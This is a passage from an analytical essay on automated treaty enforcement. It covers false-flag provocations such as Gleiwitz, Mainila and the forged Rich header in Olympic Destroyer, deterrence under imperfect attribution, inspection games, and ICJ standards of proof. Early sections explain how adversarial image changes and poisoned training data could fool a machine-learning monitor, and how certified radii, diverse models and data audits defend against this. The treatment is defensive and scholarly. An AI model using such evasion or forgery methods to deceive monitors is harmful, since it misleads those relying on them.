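Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, *σ* is 0.5, and the model labels 98% of noisy copies of a picture "launcher". Then Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05 and *R* is about 1.03. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The guarantee therefore covers turning one pixel from black to white, or shifting all 65,536 pixels of a small picture by 0.004 each. It doesn't cover a decal that changes 100 pixels by 0.3 each, because that change has a size of 3.

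An enforcer could refuse to act on any alarm with a small radius, which would exclude pictures that someone had slightly altered to cause an alarm. The guarantee does not ensure that the answer is correct, since a model can misclassify an unaltered picture. More noise can give a larger radius but also hides detail the model uses. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. The calculation is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture and took over 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 pictures, or about two minutes each. An enforcer could easily spare that time if it checked only its alarms.

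Using several different models helps if they do not share a weakness. The original attack on KataGo won only 2.5% of games against a program with a different type of network, but an attacker retrained against that program won 78%. Using different models therefore protects best against an attacker who cannot practise on all of them. Training them on different data would also help, because models that learned from the same poisoned examples could all make the same mistake.

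Checks based on physics or context can catch an attack even when no one has found the flaw in the model. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) proposes testing whether a detected object fits the rest of its scene. A treaty monitor could go further and require effects that a real violation must produce, such as a wake behind a moving ship or seismic arrival times consistent with a single location. Designers should write these checks as fixed calculations where they can, because a second learned model could also have adversarial examples.

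To guard against poisoning, the parties could audit the training data together. Each would see who had supplied every example and could challenge its label. They could also train several versions of the model, each leaving out one party's data. If an alarm against Norland disappeared in the version trained without its rival's examples, the enforcer would hold the penalty until people had examined those examples. The disagreement between versions would not prove sabotage, because the rival might have supplied the only good pictures of a real weapon.

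## False flags and provocation by third parties

An automated enforcer with sound sensors, signed data and an untampered model can still punish the wrong state if someone else arranged the breach. A false flag is a real act that one party carries out so that another gets the blame. Catalytic provocation is a third party's attempt to set two others against each other, and a false flag is one way to do it.

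A third party that wants Norland punished could arrange a real breach in three ways. It could disguise its own breach as Norland's, for example by releasing nerve agent made to Norland's known recipe. It could commit the breach on Norland's territory without Norland's consent, perhaps by running a banned computation on hijacked machines in one of Norland's data centres. Or it could pressure Norland into breaking the treaty itself. For example, if a treaty caps the troops Norland may keep near its border, and a neighbour masses an army just outside the treaty zone, Norland might exceed the cap in self-defence.

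If Norland broke the cap under such pressure, the finding against it would be correct, but the treaty would penalise only the state that reacted. A treaty could suspend the cap whenever the neighbour's army grows too large. But the drafters would have to anticipate each kind of pressure, and Norland could use the exception as an excuse to exceed the cap.

### Mainila and Gleiwitz, 1939

On 26 November 1939 shells landed near the Soviet village of Mainila, about 800 metres from the Finnish border. The same day, Molotov (1939) told Finland in *Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs* that seven shots from its territory had killed four Soviet soldiers and wounded nine. He demanded that Finland pull its troops back 20 to 25 km.

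Finland's envoy in Moscow answered the next day. In *Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow*, Yrjö-Koskinen (1939) wrote that Finnish border guards had logged the shots as they happened and judged the gun to be 1.5 to 2 km south-east of the explosions, on the Soviet side. Finland had placed no guns there that could fire across the border. He proposed a joint inquiry under a 1928 agreement between the two countries.

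The Soviet government refused. On 28 November Molotov declared that the Soviet Union no longer considered itself bound by its non-aggression treaty with Finland, arguing that one side could not violate the treaty while the other respected it. Yrjö-Koskinen again pointed to the offer of an inquiry on 29 November, and Soviet forces invaded the following day. Historians have since concluded that the Soviet security police staged the shelling. A Russian historian who checked the daily reports of Soviet troops in the area found no record of losses.

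Nazi Germany had done much the same three months earlier. Much of what is known comes from a sworn statement by Alfred Naujocks, an SS officer, which prosecutors read at the Nuremberg trial. According to the transcript on PHDN (1945), a website about Holocaust history, the security chief Reinhard Heydrich ordered Naujocks to fake a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border. Heydrich wanted "actual proof" of Polish attacks to show the foreign press.

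On the evening of 31 August, Naujocks's men seized the station, broadcast a speech in Polish and left a prisoner's body behind as a supposed attacker. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. According to the same PHDN transcript, the head of the Gestapo planned another incident in which he would dress 12 or 13 condemned prisoners in Polish uniforms, kill them by injection and then shoot the bodies for journalists to see.

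Neither government had to convince anyone who could check its claims. Hitler had told his generals that the pretext did not have to be credible, because nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth. A state that wanted an automated enforcer to punish its rival would need more convincing evidence, but it would not need its own army because the enforcer would carry out the punishment.

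Both accusers also controlled the scene and kept neutral investigators away from it. An enforcer could refuse to penalize anyone on behalf of an accuser who rejects a joint inquiry. This rule would have given the right result in both cases, but it would not stop a third party, because a third party does not have to accuse anyone openly.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, malware wiped files on computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its makers had planted clues that pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

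*The devil's in the Rich header*, published on Securelist by the Russian security company Kaspersky, explains how analysts showed that the most convincing clue was fake. Microsoft's programming tools write a hidden record, called the Rich header, into each program they build. It lists the tools used and the number of files that went into the program. The record in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same setup.

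The analysts then compared the record with the program. According to the record, the makers had used Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. No normal build could have created this combination, so someone had copied the record from Lazarus.

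They also found a second copy of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang. Its record was genuine, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

Discovering the forgery removed one piece of evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the culprit. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that American authorities blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had also used North Korean internet addresses. The paper adds that, according to the US National Security Agency, Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to hide their identity while breaking into organisations in the Middle East.

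Cisco Talos, a team of security researchers, concluded that malware samples alone had become an even weaker basis for naming a culprit. Organisations with intercepted messages or human sources may know more, but they are often the least willing to share what they know. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) point out that governments also have a reason to exaggerate how well they can trace attacks, because a reputation for tracing them deters attackers.

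A clue is much weaker evidence once someone might copy it. Suppose that 90% of Lazarus attacks carry a certain record, and that an unrelated attack carries it by accident 1 time in 1,000. The record is then 900 times as likely to appear in a Lazarus attack as in an unrelated one. If other attackers copy it in 5% of their attacks, that ratio falls to about 18. An enforcer that publicly relied on such a clue would give other attackers a reason to copy it more often.

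*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could improve the attribution of cyberattacks by analysing large amounts of complex information, but could also make attribution harder if many attackers used the same AI tools or if an AI could imitate another attacker's style.

### The catalytic-war argument

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists worried that a third party might start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin. By 1962 catalytic war had an article to itself, Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). In outline, the argument had four premises:

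1. Some third party would gain from a war between the two powers, or be desperate enough to want one.
2. It could get a nuclear weapon and set it off in one of their cities.
3. The victim would blame its main rival.
4. The victim would retaliate before finding out who was responsible.

Critics disputed each premise. Few governments would want a war whose fallout could reach them too, and few could have built and delivered a bomb at the time. A single explosion would not look like a Soviet or American first strike, which would have to destroy as much of the other side's arsenal as possible. A victim whose missiles could survive an attack had no need to retaliate within minutes. It could wait, investigate and ask the other side, which became easier when Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963. Some strategists thought nuclear war was much more likely to start with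 the escalation of a smaller conflict than with a third party's provocation.

These answers are less reassuring when enforcement is automated. A third party that wants its rival to pay a fine or lose access to its reserves risks no nuclear fallout, and may need only a computer or a small amount of a banned chemical. A small violation is also what a treaty enforcer expects to find. Most importantly, critics of the catalytic-war argument assumed that the victim would pause to think, and an automated enforcer would remove that pause unless its designers built one in.

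### How suspicion of one state frees another

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built a mathematical model of deterrence when nobody can be sure who carried out an attack. One defender faces several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only an imperfect signal, which may indicate an attack that did not happen, miss a real one or point to the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

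Punishing any state brings the defender a benefit of *y*, which is less than 1, but punishing an innocent one also costs it 1. The defender therefore punishes a state when

*probability that the state is guilty > 1 − y*

With *y* at 0.25, the defender has to be 75% sure. Each attacker compares what it would gain from attacking with how much the attack would raise its own risk of punishment. It attacks when

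*gain from attacking > risk of punishment if it attacks − risk of punishment if nobody attacks*

where the gain is measured against the harm that punishment would do. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment even when it behaves has less to lose by attacking.

When attacks are hard to attribute, more attacks by one state can encourage another to attack. Suppose two states each attack at 10% of their opportunities, and the signal cannot tell them apart. Ignoring false alarms, each has a 50% chance of being responsible for any given attack. If one state triples its attacks, the other's chance of being responsible falls to 25%. The other state then faces less risk of punishment, so it attacks more often too. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article by the same three researchers, therefore warns the United States against focusing only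 on China and Russia, since this would tempt others to attack.

Baliga and colleagues also find in their model that, other things being equal, the best states for an attacker to imitate are those that attack often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. When a signal points to such a state, the defender has little reason to suspect anyone else. An enforcer that assumed a higher base rate of violations for states with a bad record would therefore make those states more attractive to frame.

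### When better attribution helps or hurts

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, provided the defender can tell who carried out the newly detected ones. Missing an attack completely is also always better for deterrence than detecting it with a signal that points to the wrong state, because the misleading signal makes the defender less certain about other cases.

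But detecting more attacks can make things worse. In one invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and punishes a state only if Iran is more than 75% sure that state attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One signal then points to Israel with 76% certainty and another points to Saudi Arabia with complete certainty, so Iran acts on both. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

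Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. The "Saudi" signal is now right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking whenever it can. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran's certainty about the "Israeli" signal falls to 62%, and Iran stops acting on that too. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

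Looking for conclusive proof can also backfire. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. Apparent attacks without the code then look more like false alarms, so the United States punishes fewer of them. North Korea responds by attacking at 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%.

The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, as an automated enforcer would, but this does not mean punishing more often after every signal. In a third example, a defender that cannot commit punishes half the time after either a strong or a weak signal. A defender that can commit punishes 75% of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. The stronger threat deters some attacks, so a larger share of the remaining weak signals are false alarms.

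The model leaves out attackers who benefit when someone else is punished. This motive matters for automated enforcement because a rival could stage a breach to make the enforcer punish another party. The model's attackers gain only from the attack itself, and they imitate others only to avoid punishment.

### When staging a breach pays

A third party gains from staging a breach whenever

*q × G > c + d × L*

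where *q* is the chance that the enforcer punishes Norland, *G* is what the third party gains if it does, *c* is the cost of the operation, *d* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss if exposed. If the penalty is certain and public, the third party can estimate both *q* and *G* before deciding.

Suppose a third party would gain $100 million from an operation that costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost it another $200 million. Its expected cost is then $25 million. The table uses invented probabilities to compare several designs, on the assumption that the third party keeps its gain even if someone later exposes the operation.

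| Design of the enforcer | Chance of a penalty on Norland | Expected gain ($m) | Expected cost ($m) | Balance ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, at a published threshold | 80% | 80 | 25 | +55 |
| Ignores half of all alarms at random | 40% | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| Waits for an investigation, which raises the chance of exposure to 30% | 20% | 20 | 65 | −45 |
| Acts at once, with a fourfold loss for proven fabrication | 80% | 80 | 85 | −5 |
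| Acts at once and makes states answerable for their territory | 95% | 95 | 25 | +70 |

**Secret or random thresholds.** A third party that does not know the threshold cannot be sure its operation will work, but it can stage a breach large enough to exceed any plausible threshold, since the breach is real. States would also have to accept penalties under a rule they have not seen, and any official who knows the rule could leak it. Randomness protects real violators as much as innocent states. To make staging unprofitable in this example, the chance of a penalty would have to fall below 25%, so a real violator who left the same evidence would escape a penalty more than three times in four.

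Delaying enforcement has the largest effect in the table because it both lowers a provocation's chance of success and raises its chance of exposure. Kaspersky's analysts found the matching record four days after the Olympic attack began, and did not name a culprit because the match seemed "too good to be true". An enforcer that acted within hours would have had only the planted clue. Delay also gives a guilty state time to destroy evidence or finish what it was doing, and it achieves little if investigators cannot reach the scene, as at Gleiwitz, where the full story came out only after Germany had lost the war.

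A vote among governments would also slow the enforcer down, though it would make enforcement less automatic. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models how a coalition's voting rule affects both the credibility of its threats and the risk of escalation. Several voters can catch a mistake that only one of them makes, but a well-staged breach could deceive them all, and the state that staged it might have a vote.

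**Penalties for proven fabrication.** A large enough penalty would make staging a breach unprofitable, but only if exposure is reasonably likely. If the chance of exposure in the table's fourth design fell from 10% to 5%, the balance would rise from −$5 million to +$35 million. Proving who staged a breach also raises the same attribution problem. A guilty state could plant evidence that a rival had framed it, and escape punishment while the innocent rival was penalized. Penalties would do little to deter a terrorist group with no assets to seize, or a government already under every available sanction.

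Clarke and Knake proposed in 2010 that governments should be responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory, whether or not they approved it. This would give them a reason to police their own networks, and the enforcer would no longer have to prove who gave the order. It would also make a state easier to frame, because a third party would only have to commit the breach from that state's territory.

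In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into US military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators at first blamed Iraq, and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A rule that held countries responsible for attacks routed through their territory would have punished the United Arab Emirates.

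A narrower rule could require states to help investigate breaches on their territory, and penalise them only for refusing. Finland would have passed this test at Mainila, since it offered an inquiry within a day. International law has rules on when a state is responsible for the acts of private people, but a duty to cooperate could apply even when nobody knows who committed the breach. But some governments refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to guilt, as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri, and others cannot admit them because rebels control the area. A third party that knew the rule could stage a breach in such an area.

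## How sure to be before punishing, when the other side reacts

Sensors, signatures and investigations reduce doubt about a breach but rarely remove it, so an automated enforcer needs a threshold for how probable a breach must be before it punishes. A simple rule sets this threshold by comparing the harm of punishing an innocent state with the harm of letting a breach go unpunished. The rule assumes that the enforcer's behavior doesn't affect how often states cheat, although an enforcer is meant to make them cheat less.

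### Weighing the two mistakes

A government deciding whether to accuse another faces four possible outcomes, as O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, sets out. It can accuse a guilty state or an innocent one, or it can leave a guilty or an innocent state alone. The same reasoning applies to punishment. Let *G* be the gain from punishing a guilty state instead of letting it go, and *L* the loss from punishing an innocent state instead of leaving it alone. If *p* is the probability of a breach given all the evidence, punishing is the better choice when *p × G* exceeds *(1 − p) × L*. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

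*p > L ÷ (L + G)*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the enforcer should punish when a breach is more likely than not. If *L* is nine times *G*, the enforcer should wait until it is 90% sure. A refundable fine has a smaller *L* than destroying a factory, so it requires less certainty.

To calculate *p*, the enforcer needs a base rate of cheating, which depends partly on how the other side expects the enforcer to respond. If Norland expects the enforcer to let weak evidence pass, Norland has more reason to cheat, and the same alarm is then more likely to mean a breach. O'Neill therefore argues that a government has to work out both sides' decisions together, rather than estimate the chance of cheating first and choose its threshold afterwards.

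### Inspection games

An inspection game models this problem mathematically. An inspector checks whether another party is keeping a rule it may want to break, and each side chooses its behaviour knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first studies of these games in arms control to 1961. At the time, the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, so negotiators needed to know how much each inspection was worth.

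In a simpler case, Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, points out that if inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay, leaving no fines to collect. Few passengers would buy tickets if inspectors checked almost nobody. The two sides reach a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

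Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the inspectors €1.20. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when inspectors check 5% of them, because the average fine then equals the fare. Inspectors just cover their costs when 2% of passengers dodge. That 2% depends only on the cost of a check and the size of the fine, so raising the fare would increase checks but not dodging.

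### The deterrence condition

Treaty monitors also raise false alarms, which changes the calculation. Suppose the enforcer punishes after every alarm. A state that cheats receives its gain but can expect to lose the hit rate times the penalty. A state that complies can expect to lose the false alarm rate times the penalty. Complying is therefore the better choice when

*penalty × (hit rate − false alarm rate) > gain from cheating*

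Suppose cheating is worth 10 a year. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% a year, the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.75, or 13.3, to deter cheating, and a compliant state loses about 0.7 a year on average. A more suspicious enforcer with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 30% would need a penalty above 15.4, and a compliant state would lose about 4.6 a year. The second enforcer needs a larger penalty, even though it catches more cheats, because its false alarms weaken deterrence.

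When the penalty is just large enough to deter, a compliant state's average loss equals the gain from cheating divided by (likelihood ratio − 1). The likelihood ratio is 16 in the first case and about 3.2 in the second. A stricter threshold usually raises the ratio and so lowers the average loss. But if it cuts the hit rate by more percentage points than it cuts the false alarm rate, the penalty has to be larger, so each mistake does more damage.

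These figures are for a cheat that keeps its gain even when caught. If the enforcer could also take the gain away, a penalty of 2.7 would be enough in the first case.

### When to give up on deterrence

The two rules can lead to very different thresholds. The first is to weigh the evidence in each case, taking the amount of cheating as given. The second, the deterrence condition, is based on what would stop the state from cheating at all. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) shows that the better rule depends on what kind of state the inspector is probably facing. The state may be a violator, which cheats whatever the inspector does, a complier, which never cheats, or a deterrable state, which would like to cheat but will comply if the expected punishment is high enough.

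Let *d* be the probability that the state is deterrable and *v* the probability that it is a violator. An inspector who aims to deter should choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms that satisfies the deterrence condition. Only violators then cheat, so the base rate of cheating is *v*. An inspector who gives up on deterrence must expect deterrable states to cheat too, which raises the base rate to *d + v*. The best threshold for this inspector is the Bayesian one, *L ÷ (L + G)*, applied to each case.

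Weissenberger works through an example with no violators in which the two mistakes are equally bad. Suppose deterrence here requires a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%. By our calculation, deterrence is the better aim if *d* is above about 6%. Below that, the inspector should use the Bayesian threshold, which has a hit rate of about 6% and a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. A small change in the inspector's opinion of the other state can therefore move the system from punishing one complier in five to one in 500.

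If the inspector sets the threshold for deterrence even slightly too high, every deterrable state starts to cheat at once. Weissenberger therefore considers it natural to accept somewhat more false alarms than the calculation requires. When there are many possible attackers, Baliga and colleagues recommend directing tougher threats at the states that respond most to them, which may not be the most aggressive ones.

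### Why a better monitor can leave more doubt

In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification systems that would produce as little ambiguous evidence as possible. O'Neill replied that a better system can leave an observer less sure after an alarm. In this example, the state's temptation to cheat varies and the observer does not know how strong it is:

| | Original system | Improved system |
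|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 76% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a breach after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of a breach after no alarm | 50% | 3% |

The improved system's alarms are much stronger evidence of a breach, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But the state knows about the improvement and cheats far less often, so the odds of a breach before any alarm fall from about 1.14 to 0.13. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratios gives odds of 1.7 after an alarm from the original system and 1.0 after one from the improved system. An alarm from the improved system is therefore as likely to be false as true, but the observer is better off because the state cheats much less.

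A better system can lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improvement that mainly reduces false alarms makes the observer more cautious about accusing. Cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both sides still prefer the new system because false accusations fall by more than half. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also finds, paradoxically, that inspectors will use a better verification technology less often.

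Designers should therefore judge a monitor by how much cheating it prevents and how often it leads to false accusations, not by how confident people are after it raises an alarm.

### If deterrence works, every alarm is false

O'Neill's result, taken to its limit, creates a problem for any enforcer that judges each case on the evidence. If the threat of punishment deters every state, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. An enforcer that understands this will not punish after an alarm. But once states realise this, they have no reason to comply.

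Cheating then settles at a level where an alarm leaves the judge exactly at the threshold. If states cheated less than this, the judge would stop punishing and cheating would rise. If they cheated more, the judge would punish every time and cheating would fall. By Bayes' rule, the level is

*odds of cheating = (L ÷ G) ÷ likelihood ratio*

The table applies this to a judge who requires 90% certainty. In this example, cheating again gains 10 a year, and the penalty would be large enough to deter cheating if the judge always imposed it.

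| Hit rate and yearly false alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Average yearly loss to a compliant state | Cheating under a case-by-case judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 30% | 15.4 | 4.6 | 74% of the time |
| 80% and 5% | 13.3 | 0.7 | 36% of the time |
| 90% and 0.1% | 11.1 | 0.01 | 1% of the time |

A larger penalty would not reduce the cheating in the last column, because the judge would impose it less often. *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence* (Friedman and Wickelgren, 2006) finds the same for criminal trials. If jurors have imperfect information and weigh the evidence rationally, no punishment is large enough to deter all crime, though better evidence can reduce it.

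Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this problem by announcing a rule in advance and keeping to it. The best rule has the lowest false alarm rate that still deters, and the inspected state then complies. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It fails if the state suspects that the inspector will ignore the rule after an alarm, and O'Neill doubts that governments can make such a promise credible. A sensible government would not carry out a threat once doing so would harm its own interests, unless something forced it to.

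### The commitment argument for automation

An automated enforcer could be what forces it. This is the strongest argument for removing the fresh political decision after each alarm, and it runs as follows:

1. Every practical monitor sometimes raises false alarms.
2. If enforcement deterred every state, all its alarms would be false.
3. An enforcer that judged each case on the evidence would then stop punishing.
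4. States would foresee this, and some would cheat.
5. Full deterrence therefore requires an enforcer that punishes after an alarm even when the accused is probably innocent.
6. Governments cannot credibly promise to do this, but a machine that they cannot overrule would do it.

The obvious objection is that using such a machine means knowingly punishing the innocent. If it deters every violation, the only states it punishes are innocent ones. A court that convicted people it believed innocent to deter others would be a scandal, and it is not clear why states, or the people who live in them, deserve less protection.

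Defenders can reply that compliant states might accept the rule in advance, as people accept an insurance premium. With the 80% and 5% monitor, a compliant state loses about 0.7 a year on average. If it would lose 10 from a rival's breach, the rule makes up for that loss by preventing one breach every 15 years. A judge who decided case by case would let some alarms pass, but only enough to make cheating and complying equally attractive. At that point, a compliant state would still lose an average of about 0.7 a year to false alarms, and it would also face rivals that cheated 36% of the time.

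This reply is persuasive for small penalties but much less so for large ones. The 0.7 is an average, and a compliant state would lose 13.3 about once every 20 years. If the penalty could ruin a state or kill people, a good average would be little comfort to those it fell on. The burden would also be uneven, because a country with many mines and earthquakes would set off more false alarms.

States would join only if they expected to gain more than they lost. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this test to a pause in the development of advanced AI by two rival countries. Voluntary cooperation is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Deterrence needs more monitoring as the pause goes on, because growing computing power would let a secret project catch up faster and leave the other side less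 time to respond. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation can last about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. Losses from false alarms would also reduce each country's net gain. A machine that kept to its original rule could stop deterring violations as technology changed, so the treaty would need a way to update the rule.

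The argument for automation is also strongest when the monitor is least accurate. With the monitor that detects 90% of violations and has a 0.1% false alarm rate, a case-by-case judge already holds cheating to 1%, so committing to automatic punishment would add little. With the monitor that detects 95% and has a 30% false alarm rate, commitment would make a huge difference, but the machine would punish each compliant state about three years in ten. The commitment problem shrinks further if some states will cheat whatever the penalty, because a judge then has more reason to believe alarms.

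Committing in advance can even be a mistake. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, study cases in which catching an offender also repairs some of the harm, as when police recover stolen goods. An enforcer may then do better by waiting to see how serious the offence is before deciding how hard to investigate, especially when penalties are low. Their result assumes that a committed enforcer treats all offences alike. A machine could avoid much of this problem by committing to a rule that distinguishes small breaches from large ones.

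Commitment is also possible without a machine. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, say that various international safeguards systems already announce their inspection procedures in advance. But a promise to inspect is easier to keep than a promise to punish a state that is probably innocent. The AI agents proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* offer a different kind of commitment, because they would refuse to break the treaty and would not need to punish anyone.

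### What the models leave out

A rival who can forge evidence can choose when false alarms happen, whereas inspection games usually include them only as accidents that occur at a known rate. Suppose Norland faces a monitor that detects cheating 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and a penalty of 15, which is enough to deter it. If a rival then has a one in four chance each year of getting a forged alarm accepted, Norland's risk of punishment rises to about 29% if it complies and 85% if it cheats. The difference has fallen from 75 to about 56 percentage points, so cheating adds only about 8.4 to Norland's expected penalty. That is less than the 10 it could gain by cheating, so the penalty no longer deters it.

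Committing a machine to punish after every alarm makes the problem of forged evidence worse, because every forged alarm would then lead to punishment, whereas a judge who believed that nearly all alarms were false would often ignore a forged one. The argument for commitment therefore depends on keeping forged evidence out, which signed data from agreed sensors can only partly achieve.

The enforcer can't apply the deterrence condition without knowing how much a state would gain by cheating. Governments hide this, and it can change with a new leader or weapon. With the monitor that detects 80% of violations and falsely accuses compliant states 5% of the time, a penalty of 14 deters a state that would gain 10 but not one that would gain 11. Raising the penalty to 20 would deter any state whose gain was below 15, but each compliant state would lose an average of 1.0 a year to false alarms.

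The inspected state may also not know how accurate the monitor is. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a strong country trying to stop a weaker one from building a nuclear bomb, where only the strong country knows how good its intelligence is. The weaker country can prove its innocence by admitting inspectors, but this may expose military secrets or damage its prestige. If the weaker country thinks the intelligence is poor, it is more likely to build a bomb. The strong country expects this and, if its intelligence is poor, attacks regardless of what the intelligence indicates. It can therefore attack an innocent country even after its intelligence has correctly indicated that there is no bomb. Publishing a monitor's error rates would reduce this danger, though it would also help a cheat decide what to risk.

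**More than two parties.** Most of these models have one inspector and one suspect, so they allow for false alarms but not for blaming the wrong state. With several suspects, a penalty calculated as if Norland were the only one could be too small to deter it, because Norland might expect the enforcer to blame a neighbour.

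## Standards of proof in international law as thresholds for a machine

International courts also have to decide how sure they must be before they find against a state, but they express their thresholds in words. They separate three issues that are easily confused when there is only a single alarm to go on. The burden of proof determines who has to prove a fact, and so who loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is the degree of certainty a tribunal requires before it finds a fact. Attribution is the test for whether an act counts as the state's own, as a soldier's does and a private citizen's usually does not. In the Norland example, an air sampler could help prove that someone released nerve agent, but it could not show whether that person worked for Norland.

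The accuser usually bears the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has said that "the applicant must establish its case", in a passage quoted in Just Security's *Proving Genocide*. An enforcer would reverse this rule if it froze Norland's reserves in response to an alarm and left Norland to prove its innocence on appeal.

### What the International Court of Justice has required

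In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines in collusion with Albania. In its 1949 judgment, the ICJ said that such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". Britain won on the lesser charge that Albania had known about the mines and failed to warn ships. Naval experts who visited the coast for the Court had concluded that Albanian lookouts would have seen the minelaying.

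The Court accepted this indirect evidence because Albania controlled the coast and Britain could not freely look for proof there, but it required the inferences to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court also refused to presume that a state knows about every unlawful act on its territory, which protects a state when someone else has used its territory to frame it.

Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the Contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The United States withdrew from the case, but the Court still required "convincing evidence" before it ruled largely for Nicaragua in 1986. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, despite American money, training and weapons, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The judges also warned that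 numerous press reports may all come from one source and then prove no more than that source does, a point American analysts overlooked with Curveball 16 years later.

The Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 concerned a state that had already acted on its own finding. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker under the American flag and a mine damaged an American warship. It claimed self-defence, so the Court required it to prove that Iran was responsible for those attacks. The best evidence about the mine was that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching known Iranian mines. Because Iraq was also laying mines, the Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It rejected the defence, but Iran still lost its own claim, which depended on a trade treaty. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the Court had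 never explained what standard of proof it was applying.

The Court was more explicit in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to attribution. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The Court found that genocide had taken place only at Srebrenica (Martin, 2026, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*). It did not attribute those killings to Serbia, but held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish them.

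The standard therefore rises with the gravity of the charge, though the Court has never set out a scale. An enforcer's threshold should depend instead on how much harm a mistaken penalty would do compared with a missed breach. The two approaches can give different thresholds. A secret nuclear test is a grave charge, but if the only penalty is a refundable deposit, a mistake does limited harm. A graver breach also does more damage if the enforcer misses it, which is a reason to act on less evidence.

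### Myanmar and Flight MH17

On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. By nine votes to six, it held Myanmar responsible for its army's attacks on the Rohingya minority in 2017. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence and tied the level of certainty to the seriousness of the allegation. He adds that this standard is in practice indistinguishable from the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt".

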